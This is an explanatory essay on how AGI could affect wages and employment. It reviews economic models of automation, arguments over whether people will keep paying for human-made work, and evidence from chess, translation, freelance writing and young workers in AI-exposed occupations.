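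Seth Benzell and Fradkin were both still fairly optimistic about pay. Benzell gave a 70% chance, and Fradkin an 80% chance, that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Benzell also thought it more than 90% likely that labour's share would fall to between 5% and 20%. These estimates are hunches, and reading the chapter changed Benzell's wage estimate by only one percentage point.

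The Hadza foragers already live in something like a no-AGI zone, on land that is hard to farm and partly protected by legal title. People in a city would first need to get land from someone.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme ways of reaching the AGI economy. In the first, people know how to automate a job long before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. The table of farmers and builders is an example of this. Machines first take over the jobs that need the least compute, and workers move gradually into the rest. Some groups' wages fall for a while as machines take over part of their work, but total wages never fall.

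In the second, compute is plentiful and firms automate each job as soon as someone discovers how. Suppose there are 10,000 units of compute but machines can only farm, so all 100 people build. Output is 1,000, and each person earns 5.00 because food is abundant and builders are scarce. When a discovery lets machines build too, output rises to 2,600 and the wage falls to 1.00.

Everyone still earns twice as much as before the machines arrived, so Restrepo's result holds, but their pay has just fallen by 80%. His proof compares full automation with an economy with no compute. Today's economy is somewhere in between, and many people earn a premium for work that machines can't yet do. This is why Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They cite research that one of them, Neil Thompson, did with David Autor, which found that wages have fallen when automation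 took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive the market value of their work.

Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the sudden kind of transition, because AI abilities have advanced in leaps. The chip shortage of 2026 is some evidence against this, since it suggests that compute is limiting what firms can automate. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, in which a shortage of compute delays the automation of some tasks and a lack of AI ability delays the automation of others.

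They also doubt that compute will keep growing as fast as it has. Microprocessor performance improved 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although AI chips kept improving for longer. Automating a job can also remain too expensive long after it becomes possible. They cite a study that looked at tasks computer vision could already do and estimated that employing people would stay cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

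### Human teams against a more capable AI

In Restrepo's model it makes no difference whether people work alone or in large companies. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) start from the observation that companies compete as teams. They stress that their results are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, "not empirical forecasts".

Their example has 14 workers. Each has a score for coding, for writing and for coordination, which is how well they work with others.

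| Workers | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 coders | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 writers | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 2 coordinators | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill:

competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ average coding + 1 ÷ average writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 at both coding and writing, so its competence is 5, although nobody in it is good at both.

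Output also depends on the size of the firm, m, and its members' average coordination, c:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the output lost to coordinating workers, which limits the size of a firm as long as the level of coordination, c, is below 1. When c is 0.75, the best size is six people. If c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

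A balanced team of six produces 13.8 units per person, compared with 3.6 for a coder alone. Suppose an AI scores 4 at both skills and 0.80 for coordination. Its competence of 4 is more than twice that of any single person, but a firm made up of its copies produces only 12.2 units per copy, less than the human team produces per person. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. An AI that outscores every individual on a test can therefore be less productive than a group of people with different strengths.

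Firms in the example sell to two markets. In the deep market, buyers take any amount at a price of 0.3 until AI firms expand to serve it. In the niche market, the price falls as sales grow and reaches zero at 200 units, so the market never has room for a very large firm. Running one copy of the AI costs 1. A person who stays out of production gets 0.25 (their outside option). The paper compares four kinds of AI.

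| AI in the economy | AI competence | AI coordination | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators | People working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| As good as an average person | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Much more competent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Much better at coordination | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| Better at both | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | not working | 12 |

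Even an average AI lowers the wages of coders and writers by 30% and those of coordinators by 46%, because companies can run as many copies as they like and people are no longer scarce. No one loses their job, however. When the AI becomes far more competent but no better at coordination, the coders and writers move to the niche market, and the two coordinators earn more than anyone else by helping AI teams work together. If the AI is also good at coordination, the coordinators are no longer needed.

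In the last two rows, a single giant AI firm supplies the deep market at almost no cost per unit. It can't do the same in the niche market, because buyers there don't want enough for a firm to grow that large. So in the last row the coders and writers still find customers, at a price of about 0.02 per unit. They produce 13.8 units each and earn 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 they would get by staying at home. If the price fell another 7%, working would no longer pay. Imas and colleagues say this scenario describes an AI just above the threshold of superintelligence, and they do not consider what happens to human employment if the AI improves further.

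### When human employment shrinks slowly and when it collapses

To study how people lose their jobs, the paper raises the outside option from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of running an AI copy. It then improves the AI in two ways.

The first case starts with a mixed firm that employs 4.6 coders and writers (the model allows fractions of a person). The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its competence rises from 3. The firm gradually replaces people and has none left when the AI's competence reaches about 3.3.

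In the other case, the AI's competence stays at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.852. At that point, firms made up only of AIs become cheaper than firms made up only of people, and human employment drops from twelve to zero. Wages fall by only about 12% before the collapse, from 1.14 to 1, so they give little warning of it.

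The paper also proves a more general result for an economy with one kind of worker. If firms do best by mixing people and AI, they reduce the human share gradually as the AI improves. If people and AI do better in separate firms, human employment can disappear all at once when the AI firms become cheaper. The type of improvement also matters. Scores on a test of coding ability would not have changed in the second case.

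Current AI systems seem to be poor at coordination. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Toby Ord that the output of a team of AI agents grows in proportion to its size raised to the power of 0.48 to 0.68, so doubling the number of agents increases output by 39% to 60%. A giant AI firm would need an exponent above 1. They think the estimate probably understates the value of AI teams, because it leaves out how much faster teams finish. The estimate also doesn't show how close AI is to displacing human teams, because the figure of 0.75 used for humans is an assumption.

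### The assumptions that keep people in work

In Restrepo's model people can work forever because compute always has another valuable use, and because they need nothing else that AI owners want. In *Organizing Intelligence* people also have to cost less than the AI that could replace them. For a version with one kind of worker, people disappear from production when

best relative productivity + coordination advantage × ln(1 + size of an AI-only firm) ≤ outside option ÷ cost of an AI copy

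Suppose AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so people's best relative productivity is 0.5. If people score 0.1 higher for coordination and an AI-only firm would have 10 members, the second term is 0.1 × ln 11, or 0.24. Firms then employ people as long as their outside option is worth less than 74% of the cost of running an AI copy. Without the coordination advantage, the limit would be 50%.

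Someone with savings or a generous public income has a high outside option, and may turn down a job that pays 0.27 because they have something better to do. But the outside option can also stand for what a person needs to live, in which case a high one means that people can't survive on the wages firms would pay. The model predicts the same employment in both cases.

*Organizing Intelligence* and Restrepo's chapter leave out most physical capital, such as factories and roads. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) includes it and studies what happens as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. Labour income can stay above zero even then if technology makes people productive enough in their remaining tasks, or if the economy builds enough capital.

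In that model's main example, more AI workers raise people's income only if AI can't replace people too easily. The limit depends on capital's share of income. If that share is a third, the elasticity of substitution must be below 3, meaning that a 1% rise in people's relative wage makes employers cut the ratio of people to AI by less than 3%. Maxwell Tabarrok's figure for substitution between workers with and without degrees was just under 2, which would be low enough. But an AI that can learn any job may replace people much more easily than one group of people can replace another.

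In *Organizing Intelligence*, as in the previous section's worked example, cheaper goods partly offset the fall in wages. The wage of a coder or writer buys about 13.8 units of their own product both before AI and at the end. But their pay falls by 94% relative to the cost of compute, so it will buy far less housing and electricity if the prices of those keep up with that of compute.

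## Whether people will keep paying for human work

Restrepo assumes in his model that nobody would insist on a human therapist once an AI was as good as the best human one. If some customers would insist, people could keep selling their work even where machines do it better and more cheaply, because those customers are paying partly for the human. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls such products human-intrinsic goods. For example, a robot might play every note of a concert perfectly, but people who want to hear a human pianist will not consider it the same thing.

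A niche built on demand for human work would give people a valued role as well as a wage. Whether most people could earn a living wage from it depends on how strongly buyers prefer human work and whether that preference lasts as machine-made alternatives improve.

### How a mild preference could dominate spending

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell uses a small example to show that even a weak preference might be enough. People consume machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, and their satisfaction is

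10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so people could live well without human services. But machines produce more and more, while the supply of human services stays at 1 unit per person because there is never more than one worker per person.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit adds. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives total spending.

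| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of one more unit of machine goods | Value of one more unit of human services | Human services' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

In the second row, two units of machine goods at 1.35 each cost 2.71, and one unit of human services costs 0.37, which is 12% of the total. Between the third and fourth rows the quantity of machine goods doubles, but each unit loses more than 99% of its value, so people spend far less on them in total. If machines make all the machine goods without human help, the last column is also labour's share of income.

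Something similar has happened with computing. The number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold, but computing's share of the economy has fallen, according to work by the economist Chad Jones cited by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas in 2026.

Human services are also a luxury in this example. When there are 5 units of machine goods per person, anyone with less than 38% of the average income buys only machine goods, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on human services. As a society grows richer, it therefore spends a larger share of its income on human services, even if relative prices stay the same.

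Trammell thinks standard growth models underrate the possibility that people will keep paying for human work, because these models treat everything the economy makes as a single output that can be either consumed or invested. In such a model, labour keeps its share of income only if machines need people to build more machines, which he considers unlikely in the long run. But even if robots could build robots without help, people might still spend most of their money on concerts by human musicians.

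The result depends on the ceiling of 10 units on the satisfaction people can get from machine goods. Extra machine goods can't raise satisfaction past that ceiling, so once people have enough of them, they would rather have a concert ticket than twice as much of everything else.

### Trammell's doubts about his own example

Trammell expects the preference for human work to slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it. One reason is that other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches, minerals, historical artefacts and patented products. If the example included one other good in fixed supply that people enjoyed as much as human services, human services could take at most half of spending. With nine such goods, they could take at most a tenth. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up slightly less, and wages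 in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

Contests between rivals could also absorb a lot of money. If one company doubles its advertising, its competitors may double theirs, and each may still want more. Trammell gives military equipment, cybersecurity and legal services as other examples. Spending on lawyers might level off once extra lawyers stopped affecting verdicts. But if the side with the larger army always won, countries could spend an ever larger share of their income on weapons.

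Some people may also never tire of what machines can provide. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible might pay for more and more happy artificial minds, and many people would pay for extra years of life. Even a few such people could matter a great deal, because someone who always wants more capital saves more than everyone else and eventually owns most of it. Imas replied in the interview that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and that they built libraries before they died. However, Trammell expects competition for status to favour machines in the long run, since a billionaire can show off by owning a rocket company as well as by employing a large household staff.

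New inventions could keep giving people more to buy besides human work. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. He makes the same point with Coca-Cola. The original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today. Its maker could limit supply to keep the price up, but other companies invented drinks that people bought instead.

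His last objection is about time. Watching a play or talking to a therapist takes an hour that the customer could have spent on something else, and the alternatives keep improving. A second formula shows the effect:

(1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human services, and N is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with a human is always worth 1, and an hour with machines is worth N × (1 − e^(−K)). If K is 2 and N is 1, the machine hour is worth 0.86, so the person spends all their time on human services. If N rises to 2, the machine hour is worth 1.73, so the person spends no time on human services.

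Human workers could not win these customers back by charging less. Trammell says that rich people who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi would not take an Uber with a human driver even if it were free. Appetite and space at home are also limited, so even a free meal cooked by a person would displace a better one, and a free handmade chair a more comfortable one. This objection is more serious for workers than the others, which allow wages to rise while labour's share of income falls. If this one is right, people could have nothing to sell that anyone wants.

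The formula exaggerates how suddenly this would happen, because it makes every hour with a human worth the same. Most people would probably value their first hour of human company in a week much more than their fortieth. They would then cut back on human services as machines improved, but keep the hours that mattered most. But friends and family might provide those hours for free.

### Imas's case for a relational sector

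Alex Imas, who co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence* and is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that jobs will move to what he calls the relational sector, goods and services whose value depends partly on the person providing them. He includes the work of nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, hotel and restaurant staff, clergy and craftspeople, as well as artists.

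His argument starts with the shift in spending from food to other things as farming shrank. He cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. If AI makes most goods cheap, real incomes will rise again, so his argument depends on what people buy as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

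Imas opens with Starbucks, which could have automated more fully than almost any other business. The company tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive said that comfortable seats and handwritten notes on cups had persuaded customers to stay longer.

He also has a psychological reason to expect this demand to last. People want some things more when others cannot have them, and making more copies does not satisfy that desire. In experiments Imas ran with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone.

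Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI involvement weakens this effect. People bid real money for art prints, and the researchers varied whether a human or an AI had made the print and how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to an AI-made one. In the interview with Patel, Imas said exclusivity made no difference for AI prints, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but in both accounts exclusivity added more to human work. Exclusivity can raise the price of a thing only while most people go without it, so the experiment is better evidence about luxury goods than about nursing or teaching.

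Imas expects labour's share of income to fall but remain substantial, and he points out that the more relational parts of the American economy already employ nearly 50 million people. He limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that export cheap goods could lose their customers to automated factories, without the incomes to support a relational sector of their own.

Trammell replied in a comment under the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, he wrote, but they spend almost nothing on human performers. He thinks this is because people kept inventing other things to buy. Billionaires' spending today is therefore weak evidence of how an equally rich middle class would spend in the future, when it would have better machine-made goods to choose from.

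Imas answered that performers are the wrong example, because many ordinary jobs have a relational part. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. If machines take over everything except the talking, and patients will pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a person, the doctor still has a job. He also thought medieval spending was a poor guide, because a medieval lord could not buy a cheap machine-made substitute for a craftsman's work, as rich people can now. Trammell replied that today's rich may prefer human services only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would like better.

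They came to agree that the question is whether new machine-made goods will draw spending away from human work faster than rising incomes push spending towards it. Both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of national income has fallen anyway as new technology expanded the uses of capital. So in recent decades technology has had the stronger effect.

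The 50 million jobs are weaker evidence than they look. A hospital hires nurses because no machine can yet wash and turn a patient safely, so we can't infer much from the number of nurses about how many patients would pay extra for a human once a machine could do the work. Imas accepts that this information is missing. In the interview he proposed asking people what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a person did one part of it. Without such data for many jobs, he said, nobody can tell which belong in the relational sector.

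### What people pay for human-made art, stories and games

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for the AI equivalent. They were not spending any money, so their answers may not reflect what they would actually pay.

Researchers have also shown people the same work under different labels. In research on art that Columbia Business School describes, people rated pictures with an AI label as less creative and less valuable than pictures with a human label, with human-AI collaborations in between. The same research found a possible benefit for artists. According to *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), people valued a picture with a human label more when they saw it next to pictures with AI labels than next to other human-made ones.

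MIT Sloan reports a slightly different pattern in work by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague. People rated content more highly when they knew a human had made it, but knowing an AI had made it did not lower their ratings. Music listeners behave more like the art viewers. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (2026) describes research in which people enjoyed and even preferred AI songs until they learned that AI had made them.

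Labels matter so much because people are bad at telling whether a human made something. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-made. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between pictures and between people. This held for both AI-made and human-made favourites.

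The people who most disliked AI art were not much better at avoiding it. Of them, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked AI art most. In every group, between a third and two fifths chose an AI-made favourite and believed a human had made it. Chen and colleagues found a similar link between liking a work and believing a human made it in an earlier experiment, in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who had written them. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale, although they rated the AI poems higher on average.

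The picture test involved no money, and its participants were all readers of one blog. But it suggests that a seller could satisfy many people's taste for human art by labeling AI art as human-made. Human artists can charge extra only if buyers can trust the label, much as Harris Tweed weavers depend on the law that defines their cloth.

When people spend money, the preference for human work looks weaker. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story and gave it to about 650 Americans. They told half the readers that an AI had written it and the other half that a human had. Readers who were told it was by an AI judged it more predictable and less authentic. But the story stopped halfway, and both groups gave up about the same amount of their study payment to read the ending.

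The largest test with real money produced an even less encouraging result for human workers. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 American participants. In the first study, 296 people each designed three games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds and testing the result after each. They then acted as buyers for each other's games. In the second study, 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators made games in the same way. In the third, 549 other people took part only as buyers.

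The rival games had no human designer. An AI model wrote one paragraph of ideas, and the same coding agent turned it into a game, with no chance to test or improve it. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. A computer then drew a random price, and buyers paid it only if it was below their stated maximum, so they had no reason to overstate or understate that maximum.

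In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. Professionals' games did better than amateurs' but still fell 0.16 standard deviations short of the AI's. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative. The best human games did not beat the AI's best.

Only some buyers knew who had designed each game. Across the studies, buyers who did not know offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. Knowing the designer narrowed the gap by 0.8 cents, which is well within the range of chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

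The experiment cannot rule out a modest preference for human work. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the human label could be worth up to 6 or 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the average price of a human-designed game. The label said that the human designer had worked with an AI. Since people in the art research valued such collaborations less than purely human work, a game that a person had programmed alone might have earned a larger premium. Conlon and Schwardmann add that buyers might care more if they knew the designer, and that the findings may not apply to markets with stars, such as music and books.

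The designers enjoyed the work. About 81% were at least moderately proud of their games, and at the start they were willing to pay an average of 41 cents to do the task rather than skip it. They expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17 cents, but changed their minds as soon as they read its ideas. Watching the AI make a game slightly reduced their pride in the games they made afterward. This suggests that people could lose some of their satisfaction in a valued role while still doing the work.

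Evidence from a real marketplace also suggests that labels give artists only limited protection. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared an online image marketplace before and after it admitted AI images, which sellers had to label. Buyers bought more images in total, but AI images crowded out the work of artists who did not use AI. However, people may care very little about who made an illustration for a website but a lot about who made a painting for their home.

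### Care, therapy, teaching and the courts

Imas's argument depends more on nurses and teachers than on artists, but in nursing and teaching, researchers have mostly measured ratings and results rather than what people pay.

In medicine, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical written advice but told some it came from a doctor, some that it came from an AI, and others that it came from a doctor using AI. People who were told AI was involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, even if they were told a doctor was involved too. They were also somewhat less willing to follow it.

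The preference is clearest for emotional support. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but people found them more supportive if they believed a human had written them. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. When participants wanted that kind of support, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

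This is good evidence for a human-intrinsic good, because the words were the same and only the supposed author differed. But the people who felt better were reading an AI's words attributed to a human, so a dishonest company could sell them the same comfort without employing anyone to write it.

People also accept AI help when it works. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks of use, the depressed participants' symptoms had fallen by about half on average, a much bigger improvement than among people on a waiting list. That comparison is realistic for many people, who would otherwise get no therapy. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. But nobody in the trial could choose a human therapist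 instead, so we don't know which they would have preferred or what they would have paid.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class with experienced teachers. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. If AI explains physics better, fewer schools will need people to do it, though parents may still want a person to look after a class of six-year-olds and notice when one of them is unhappy.

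In court, people want a human judge partly because they expect a better decision. In two experiments, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that Americans considered a hearing before an AI judge less fair than one before a human. The gap shrank when the AI let people speak and explained its decision clearly. It came more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that only a human could understand them, so the preference for human judges could fade as AI judges improve.

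Laws also reserve some of these jobs for people, including those of judges, jurors and many licensed professionals, whatever the customer would prefer. Trammell regards such rules as transitional, because political systems have changed many times and those that use AI well may outcompete the rest. But a forty-year transition would still protect someone in one of these jobs for a whole career.

People's tastes may change before machines can do all these jobs. The consulting firm Baringa found that about three quarters of American consumers wanted to know whether AI had created what they were watching or reading, down from 81% in 2024. The share who wanted creative companies to be open about the AI they use fell from 69% to 61%. These are small changes over a short period, and 53% were still uncomfortable with content that a human had made with AI's help. Imas thinks the preference for people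 could grow stronger over generations, since people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But evolution is much slower than the spread of a new technology, and children who grow up with AI tutors and companions may feel differently about them.

### How many people this demand could employ

Total pay for human work could hold up even if labour's share of income became small. Its distribution would depend on which kinds of human work customers wanted, and could range from billions of people sharing the money to a few stars taking most of it.

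A famous singer can sell recordings to a billion people, so demand for human music might support only a small number of rich performers. Trammell mentions this as one way labour could keep a noticeable share of income while typical wages fell to a tiny fraction of GDP. But a nurse or childcare worker can look after only a few people at a time, so if customers insisted on humans for such work, they would have to hire a great many, as Imas expects.

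Demand for human work also depends on how many people can pay for it. Suppose that 1% of people own the machines and have nearly all the income, and that each of them pays for one-to-one human company for all 112 of their waking hours each week. At 40 hours a week per worker, each owner needs 2.8 workers, so together they employ 2.8% of the population. They could employ more people as cooks, gardeners and tailors, whose work takes up little of the owner's time, as kings did when they kept large courts. But a servant with one rich employer and many rivals for the job would have little bargaining power.

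If most people had income from shares or public payments, human work would have many more customers. They could hire each other as teachers, carers and entertainers, and each would have enough time to use what they bought. The preference for human work would then spread money around, but the money would first have to come from the shares or public payments.

Workers' spending cannot replace that outside income, because part of what they spend goes to the owners of machines, as Moravec and Patel both noted. Suppose the owners spend $100 on human services. If every worker then spends half their pay on other workers' services, total human pay comes to $200. If they spend only a tenth, because the rest goes to food, housing and electricity, the total is about $111.

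Imas and Trammell mostly assume that the customers are human. When Patel asked what would happen if AI systems came to control spending, Imas said he saw no reason they would prefer to deal with people. An AI firm that kept reinvesting its profits in more computers might never buy a human service.

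## Jobs in which machines already compete with people

Imas and Trammell disagree about what customers will want decades from now. In a few trades, customers already choose between people and machines that are better or much cheaper. Some of these trades still employ as many people as before, some still pay as well, and others have kept only a few workers.

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006 another program, Deep Fritz, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, and no champion has played a serious match against a program on equal terms since. Free software on a phone now plays better than any human.

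Human chess has grown anyway. The number of grandmasters has risen from fewer than 100 in 1972 to well over 1,500 now. The website Chess.com passed 100 million accounts in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, helped by the pandemic and a popular television series. Programs play much stronger games against each other in their own championship, but few people watch. Spectators want a contest between people, and the rules preserve it by banning computer help. Organisers scan players for hidden devices, and websites close the accounts of cheats.

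Prize money for the world chess championship has not kept up with inflation. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after adjusting for inflation. Computers may have little to do with the decline, since the 1990 match was part of a famous rivalry and players can now also win prizes at newer events.

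Nobody publishes reliable figures on chess players' incomes. People in the game often guess that a few dozen players, out of several hundred thousand with an international rating, can live comfortably on prizes and appearance fees. Most grandmasters also teach, write or play for club teams. Levy Rozman, who has more than five million subscribers on YouTube, never became a grandmaster. His viewers could get better moves from a free program, but they like his explanations and jokes. So chess players kept their numbers and a valued role, but earning a living from playing was rare before computers and still is.

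People did less well as partners for the machines. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any mix of people and programs, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Programs then improved until a human partner could add very little. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult a computer, nearly every game is now a draw.

### Translation and freelance writing

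Translators are less protected from machine competition than chess players, because someone reading a washing machine manual doesn't care who translated it. Translators have faced this competition since Google Translate started in 2006.

The Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 American local labour markets after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse in places where people used Translate more. A second method, meant to separate the software's effect from other local differences, supported this result. In a summary published by Convoco, they estimate that there were about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they would otherwise have expected, so the loss in those years was mostly slower growth. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, on the Financial Times's Chinese site, adds that translators' pay began to fall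 relative to the average at about the same time, and that their numbers have dropped more recently.

Online freelance markets react faster, because customers buy one job at a time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that took advantage of Google Translate adding languages at different times. Sales of routine translations fell by 13% to 20% in the affected language pairs. After ChatGPT appeared, customers posted fewer writing and translation jobs. Some freelancers left, but the number of jobs fell faster, so those who stayed had more competition. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites another study in which freelance postings for writing and programming fell by about 21%.

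The review also reports that the remaining jobs tended to be more complex and better paid. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if low-paid jobs disappear. Suppose a website lists five jobs at $20 and five at $60, for an average of $40. If four of the $20 jobs disappear, the average rises to about $53, even though the remaining jobs pay the same as before.

Many translators now correct a machine's draft instead of writing their own. In Estonia, customers paid an average of about €12 a page in 2019, and some tenders now offer less than €8, according to the Russian-language Press.lv article *ИИ уже забрал часть работы*. The effect on a translator's income depends on how much faster editing is than translating. Someone who used to translate 8 pages a day at €12 earned €96. At €8 a page, she needs to finish 12 pages to earn the same, and if she finishes only 10, she earns €80.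 If every translator went from 8 pages a day to 12, customers would have to order 50% more pages to keep them all busy.

Translation companies are under the same pressure. *AI’s Improved Accuracy Squeezes Translation Industry in Japan*, published by Nippon.com, reports that the combined sales of 100 firms fell by 9.7% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, while their profits fell by 70.7%, from ¥3.1 billion to ¥920 million. The research company behind the figures blames price competition, since anyone can now translate a simple text for free. Still, 32 of the 100 firms reported higher sales.

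In a Swedish union survey described in Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, 36% of translators said AI had made work harder to find and 46% said it was pushing pay down. A third had changed careers or were thinking about it. These are translators' own impressions, but they fit the price data.

Customers still pay for people where mistakes have serious consequences. Realtid describes a medical text in which an AI system turned "micro" into "milli", which would make a dose a thousand times too high. It also reports a check of 119 Wikipedia articles that a charity had translated with AI. Human editors changed 27% of the machine's text before publication, and three quarters of their corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced. Only 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning, but an editor has to read everything to find them. Errors have become harder to spot as AI has improved,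 because incorrect sentences now sound natural too.

This part of the niche depends on the machine's mistakes and would shrink as the machine improved. The 19 professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) see their work as more than catching errors, and several worry that automation is displacing a necessary human element. The falling rates suggest that many customers won't pay for that element. People still work as translators, and some specialists still earn well, but jobs and pay are both declining.

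### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists call an occupation exposed to AI if language models could do or speed up many of its tasks. Accounting, for example, is more exposed than plumbing. The most detailed study of exposed workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026.

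Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study reports this as a 19% gap, because for every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%.

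The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers rather than firing them. Young workers left jobs exposed to AI no more often than other jobs, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it for help with a task.

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether differences other than exposure could explain the result. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25.

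| Differences between occupations allowed for | Employment growth in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Allowing for education makes the most difference, and the last estimate is small enough to be due to chance. That may be because demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. The exposed occupations also followed a different trend during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early signs, not as proof that AI caused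 the losses.

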